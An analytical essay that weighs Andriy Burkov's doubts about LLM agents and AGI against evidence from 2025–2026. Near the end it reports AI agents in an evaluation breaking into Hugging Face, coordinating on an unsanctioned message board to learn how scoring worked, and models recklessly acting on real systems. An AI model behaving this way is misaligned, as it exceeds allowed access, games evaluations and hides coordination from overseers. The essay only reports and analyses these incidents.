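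Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI itself. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, so their argument depends heavily on an uncertain number. The panel's forecasts have a different weakness, which is that they date from April and May, when progress was already fast by the panel's own standards. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. An Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

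The AI Futures group has been wrong in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, which they later revised to about 75%. By November, progress was faster than their newer model had predicted. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023–2026* (2026) shows members of the group moving their dates later during 2025 and two of them moving theirs earlier again in 2026, which would not happen if the date always stayed 25 years away.

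Past failures tell us little about which of these forecasts is right. Suppose one person expects AGI in 2030 and another in 2100. Both would have expected Simon's forecast for 1985 to fail, so its failure gives us no reason to prefer either view. It does give us a reason to distrust confident dates. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that anyone forecasting AI should allow for much more uncertainty, which means taking both earlier and later dates seriously. Pessimists can be badly wrong too, as Graves's doubt about meaningful language shows. It is better to judge a new forecast by its evidence, and the evidence in 2026 includes measurements of working systems, which Simon didn't have.

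### Alignment and existential risk

Burkov discusses alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, in two short paragraphs in chapter 6. One describes learning from human rankings, and the other describes constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. He is concerned that models trained on internet text may give "harmful or misaligned responses". He doesn't discuss systems that pursue goals of their own.

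Burkov comes closer to the dangers of software that acts in his short section on security. He warns that attackers can insert instructions into a program's input, and that this is most serious when the program can read emails or run system commands. Neither the table of contents nor the index lists existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Because the book is an introductory programming textbook, that omission isn't evidence that Burkov thinks the risk is small.

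## Do Burkov's doubts about agents and AGI follow from how the models work?

Before his March 2025 interview on the Super Data Science Podcast, Burkov emailed Krohn that AI agents "won't fly", meaning that they would never work in real life. He argued that a single agent is just a rebranded LLM and that nobody can debug several agents working together. In the interview he added that LLMs don't plan, have no agency of their own and can't tell what they don't know.

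These claims need separate tests, since an agent could be bad at one of these things and good at another. Burkov's interviews about the book date from 2025 and don't show whether he has since changed his mind, so the evidence from 2026 tests only the views he expressed then.

### Problems unlike the training data

Burkov's main argument is that LLMs are good at in-distribution problems, those similar to their training data, but that a business can't tell whether its own problem is one of them because most developers keep their training data secret. A company's engineers try some inputs of their own, get sensible results and release the product. Then customers send inputs that nobody imagined, and the answers can be wrong to any degree. The engineers don't know whether a few more training examples would fix the problem or no number would be enough.

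In *LLMs Are Useful Liars with Andriy Burkov*, a June 2025 interview with Kimberly Nevala for Pondering AI, Burkov gave the example of a company that needs a replacement part for a tractor. A different supplier sells one under another description, in a slightly different material. Burkov is almost certain that an agent would buy a part for a BMW, because the web has little detail about the inside of a tractor. By the same reasoning, agents should do best at research on the web, which supplied much of their training data. He told Krohn that this use "might work", though he doubted that many businesses need it.

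The argument is older than LLMs. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus traces it to his 1998 paper on an earlier kind of neural network that failed on simple mathematics and sentence prediction outside its training distribution.

The way the models work partly supports this worry, since training doesn't guarantee good answers on unfamiliar problems. But it doesn't rule them out either, so people have to measure how far a skill carries over. Burkov's own team has seen it carry over a long way. They used to label salary examples by hand for each language, but now they reuse labels from other languages when they add a country.

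ARC-AGI-3 is a more demanding test of novelty. It puts an AI system into small game-like worlds without instructions, so the system has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, people could solve every world and the best models scored under 1% (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). These results strongly supported Burkov's view until November, when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard test setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

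A defender of Burkov could point out that developers had eight months to train on similar games and may have done so, which would have made the test in-distribution. But if every failure counts as out-of-distribution and every success as in-distribution, we can't use the argument to predict which tasks agents will fail at. It still works as advice to buyers, who can't know this in advance and should test agents on real data.

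### Do agents do useful work?

The prediction that agents would never work in real life is easier to check, and it was wrong. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Nearly three in five projects still fell short, so a client couldn't hand over a project without checking the result.

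Programming changed earlier. Burkov had told Krohn that he respected Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, for being careful in what he said about agents. In February, Willison (2026) quoted Karpathy's judgement that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". By that account, Burkov was right about coding agents when he spoke and for most of the following year. Marcus likewise judged in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that agents hadn't proved reliable in 2025. Early in 2026, the agent Claude Code was writing 4% of the public code changes on GitHub, according to a figure quoted in *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5*. That figure measures use but doesn't measure the quality of the code.

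Burkov thought agents would struggle most on a company's internal network, with its old software, outdated documents and private code. Agents sent in to find and fix problems there would "break their teeth", he said, because they would be seeing all of it for the first time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) partly tests this, since the company's agents work on its own research. In October 2026 they completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code that serves models. OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to hand over, and the company is unusually well placed to adapt its agents to its own systems, so a tractor company would probably get worse results.

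*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, a July 2026 podcast episode, treats the gap between tidy test tasks and messy real work as one of the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Burkov saw that gap early but wrongly treated it as permanent. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini warns against this kind of confidence, arguing that nobody knows of clear limits on LLMs. He also thinks the approach could still stall, and recommends wide margins of error in both directions.

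### Long chains and teams of agents

Burkov has a better argument for unreliability in his description of his own work. A system that builds web-scraping robots might need 15 decisions in a row, such as which link leads to the careers page and which text is a job title. His team can put an LLM in all 15 places and have a prototype almost at once. But if each decision is wrong 15% of the time, the errors accumulate:

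chance that all the decisions are right = (chance that one is right)^(number of decisions)

If each decision is 85% accurate, a chain of three succeeds about 61% of the time and a chain of 15 about 9%. Burkov therefore replaces the weakest LLMs with models his team has trained and measured. At 99% accuracy per decision, a chain of 15 succeeds about 86% of the time.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. An agent that runs its code, sees it crash and tries again breaks the second assumption. If checking repaired four out of five mistakes, each step's chance of success would rise from 85% to 97%, and the chain of 15 would succeed about 63% of the time. Checks like these work well for code, which either runs or doesn't. They work badly for tasks where a mistake looks like a success, such as ordering a tractor part, because the wrong part can still arrive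 on time and in good condition.

Several agents working at once are also hard to debug, as Burkov knows from his doctorate. To debug ordinary software, a programmer stops it at a chosen line and steps through it, watching how each value changes. If 25 agents run independently, stopping one leaves the others running, and the situation changes during the inspection. Burkov says an LLM agent is a black box even when stopped. He proposes full control over every agent, with a fixed schedule and a protocol for messages, so that engineers can spot abnormal exchanges.

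*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) supports Burkov's distrust of teams of agents. It examines why groups of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, with agents in teams checking less and more often ignoring problems or passing them on. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help.

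The same results count against the word "undebuggable". The researchers found a cause and two remedies by comparing how differently organised teams behaved. This method is closer to managing a department than to debugging code, and it gives weaker guarantees, but it is still a way to find and correct faults.

### Planning and the comparison with teleportation

When Krohn asked when AGI might arrive, Burkov replied that saying we may have it in the future is like saying we may have teleportation. He then gave a reason to think AGI is more likely than teleportation: evolution has already produced human intelligence. Nobody has a working example of teleportation to study.

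He argued that evolution gave humans the ability to plan without a time limit. A monkey that needs a stick to reach a banana will sleep on the stick to have it the next day, but if the bananas stop for more than three or four days, it throws the stick away. People keep the stick just in case, and they worry about a climate they won't live to see. In his view, LLMs have no such ability and are reactive: "You ask a question, it gives you an answer."

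More specifically, he told Nevala that when a model starts a summary, "it doesn't know where it will end". He said it picks a first word, then a second that fits the first, and an unlucky choice of "tomato" over "potato" can commit it to writing about tomatoes. This doesn't follow from next-token prediction. A model outputs one token at a time, but the computation behind a single token can include information about words much further on.

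Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic observed Claude 3.5 Haiku doing this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They looked inside the model for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a rhyming second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

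These interventions show that the intended ending helped shape the words before it. They don't show planning in every task, and the researchers say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A line of verse is also a very short span to plan over compared with a lifetime. But Burkov claimed that models lack this ability, and one clear case is enough to refute that.

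His standard is also higher than most agents need. Booking a hotel takes only a few steps of planning, and a monkey's horizon of a day or two would be enough. Planning over decades may matter for AGI, but its absence can't explain why an agent would fail at an afternoon's office work.

Burkov's description also leaves out the loop in which an agent program runs the model. A single call to an LLM takes in text, returns probabilities and ends, but the program calls the model repeatedly, each time adding the results of the last action and any notes the model has written. A plan can persist in those notes. Burkov partly concedes this when he tells Nevala that reasoning models do better because they can draw on what they have already written.

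### Knowing what it doesn't know

Burkov's second requirement for AGI is an awareness of its own ignorance. Someone who knows little about astronomy will chat about it but send you to a specialist if the answer matters. Burkov told Nevala that LLMs "don't know what they don't know", and that certainty scores wouldn't help because neural classifiers typically give scores of 90% or more whether or not they are right.

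He tested this on o3-mini, an OpenAI model that displayed some of its reasoning. He asked whether his new book was good, expecting the model to have no information about a book published after its training. According to the displayed reasoning, the book seemed to be new and the model had little information about it, but Burkov had a good reputation. The answer was that experts and readers praised the book, with no indication that this was a guess.

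In Burkov's own account of the test, the model's reasoning included the fact that information was missing, but its answer left this out. That suggests a different fault from the one Burkov infers, which is that the model can't distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't.

Lindsey and colleagues found a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that could produce similar mistakes. Features associated with declining to answer are active by default, and "known entity" features suppress them when the model recognises a name. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but says it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers activated the known-entity features for Batkin, the model made up a sport for him.

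The mechanism can also misfire without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Karpathy, the model gave a famous one that he didn't write. His name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the model's caution, even though the model couldn't recall a paper by him. Burkov's test similarly combined a familiar author with an unfamiliar book. He tested a different model, o3-mini, so this is only a plausible explanation of what it did.

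Burkov dismisses attempts to train models to admit ignorance as "hacks". His evidence is a Chinese model that said it had never heard of Andriy Burkov and then correctly said he wrote *The Hundred-Page Machine Learning Book*. That's a fair criticism of one crude attempt. But the known-entity features show that a model can have an unreliable internal signal of what it knows, which gives developers something to improve.

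His own solution for business avoids relying on the signal. At TalentNeuron, an LLM turns a customer's question into a structured search, the customer sees how the system interpreted it, and a template presents figures taken straight from the database. The figures can still be wrong, but the LLM can't invent them. This works only for a limited range of questions, though few approaches would handle those better.

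### Whose goals are they?

"Even if you call it agent, they don't really have agency," Burkov told Krohn. The system acts like an agent because someone wrote in its instructions that it is one. He told Nevala that if you ask it to state its goal, it will reword what you typed, and you may be impressed by how well it seems to understand you.

His standard for an agent comes from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the widely used textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. As he summarises it, an agent acts in an environment it has been optimised for, receives feedback and uses that feedback to choose the best next action. A general-purpose LLM with a new prompt doesn't qualify, because nobody has optimised it for the business using it.

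In March 2025 that was a reasonable description of many products. But in the same conversation with Krohn, Burkov called DeepSeek's R1 probably the most important event in language models since ChatGPT, partly because its training relied on automatically checked rewards. Developers who apply the same method to tasks with tools and many steps are optimising a model through feedback from an environment, as his definition requires. Some LLM agents can therefore be real agents by his own standard.

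In one sense the goal clearly came from outside, but that doesn't determine whether the agent is pursuing it. An assistant whose employer tells her to book a hotel didn't choose that goal either, and she still compares prices and finds another hotel when the first is full.

Agents working on a task that people assigned can also adopt intermediate goals that nobody gave them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Burkov did say that the agency a prompt lends would "sometimes" fail and the system would do something else, but he seems to have had malfunction in mind, whereas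 these agents coordinated.

### Does "only mathematics" rule out agency?

In the notes to another interview about the book, the host writes that, in Burkov's view, LLMs are "neither magic nor conscious" but fairly simple mathematics on an enormous scale. According to the notes, a true agent needs motivation and goals of its own, and an LLM only simulates the desire to achieve the goals it is given.

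The step from mathematics to lack of agency needs another premise, that mathematics of this kind can't implement agency. Without it, the argument would also rule out agency in a chess program, which is only arithmetic but looks several moves ahead, chooses moves that lead towards winning and changes course when its opponent plays an unexpected move. According to the notes, the same LLM design gives garbage after training on a handful of records and good results after training on a vast number. The equations are the same in both cases, so what the model can do must depend on what it has learned.

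The philosopher John Searle gave the missing premise its best-known defence in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He argued that simulating thought doesn't produce thought, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. Applied to LLMs, the argument is that only a creature with something at stake has goals. An animal dies if it fails to find food, whereas an LLM loses nothing when it fails, and its output will support or oppose a policy depending on the prompt. On this view, the goals belong to the people who write the prompts and read the results, just as the meaning of a shopping list belongs to the shopper.

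One reply is that simulating some activities amounts to doing them. Simulated rain isn't wet, but a simulated calculator really does add, because adding consists of getting from the right inputs to the right outputs by a suitable process. Planning seems more like adding than like rain. If a program represents an outcome, works out which actions lead to it and adjusts when something goes wrong, it's hard to say what its planning lacks. The program may still not experience anything or care about the result, and Searle's argument is much stronger on those points. The chess program shows that planning doesn't require experience or caring, since few people think it feels anything about winning.

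So the mathematics doesn't settle whether models are conscious, and it doesn't rule out agency in the sense that matters for predicting behaviour. Burkov may not need to claim that it does. He tells Krohn that some unknown feature of humans makes us planners, and that finding it would be a breakthrough. This implies that today's networks lack the feature but future ones could have it. The claim about today's networks is empirical, and researchers can test it as they tested the rhyme.

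### Unreliable agents can still be dangerous

Burkov makes no argument about human extinction in his conversations with Krohn and Nevala. The closest he comes is a remark about nuclear weapons. He says we would need something like an AGI that we could trust as we trust a person before we could let agents work overnight without worrying that they will enter the codes and launch the missiles. Even then he would want safeguards, because people aren't reliable either. That is why some doors need two people to turn two keys, placed too far apart for one person to reach both.

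The two-key rule works because two guards are unlikely to fail together. If each guard independently fails once in 100 occasions, both fail together once in 10,000. But two copies of the same model may make the same mistake on the same input, in which case the second adds almost no protection.

Burkov uses "unreliable" both for agents that can't do what you ask and for very capable agents that go beyond what you ask. The first fault limits the damage an agent can do, since one that can't find a tractor part is unlikely to get through a secure network. The second becomes more serious as agents become more capable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that its models had discounted evidence that they were acting on real systems and had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly.

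None of this requires an agent to want anything for itself. Someone can agree with Burkov that an LLM's goals are borrowed and its behaviour is hard to predict, and for those reasons refuse to give it access to anything important. He doubted agents partly because he expected them to remain incapable, and the results of 2026 are strong evidence against that. His warning that nobody can fully inspect or control them has held up much better, and it matters more now that agents are more capable.
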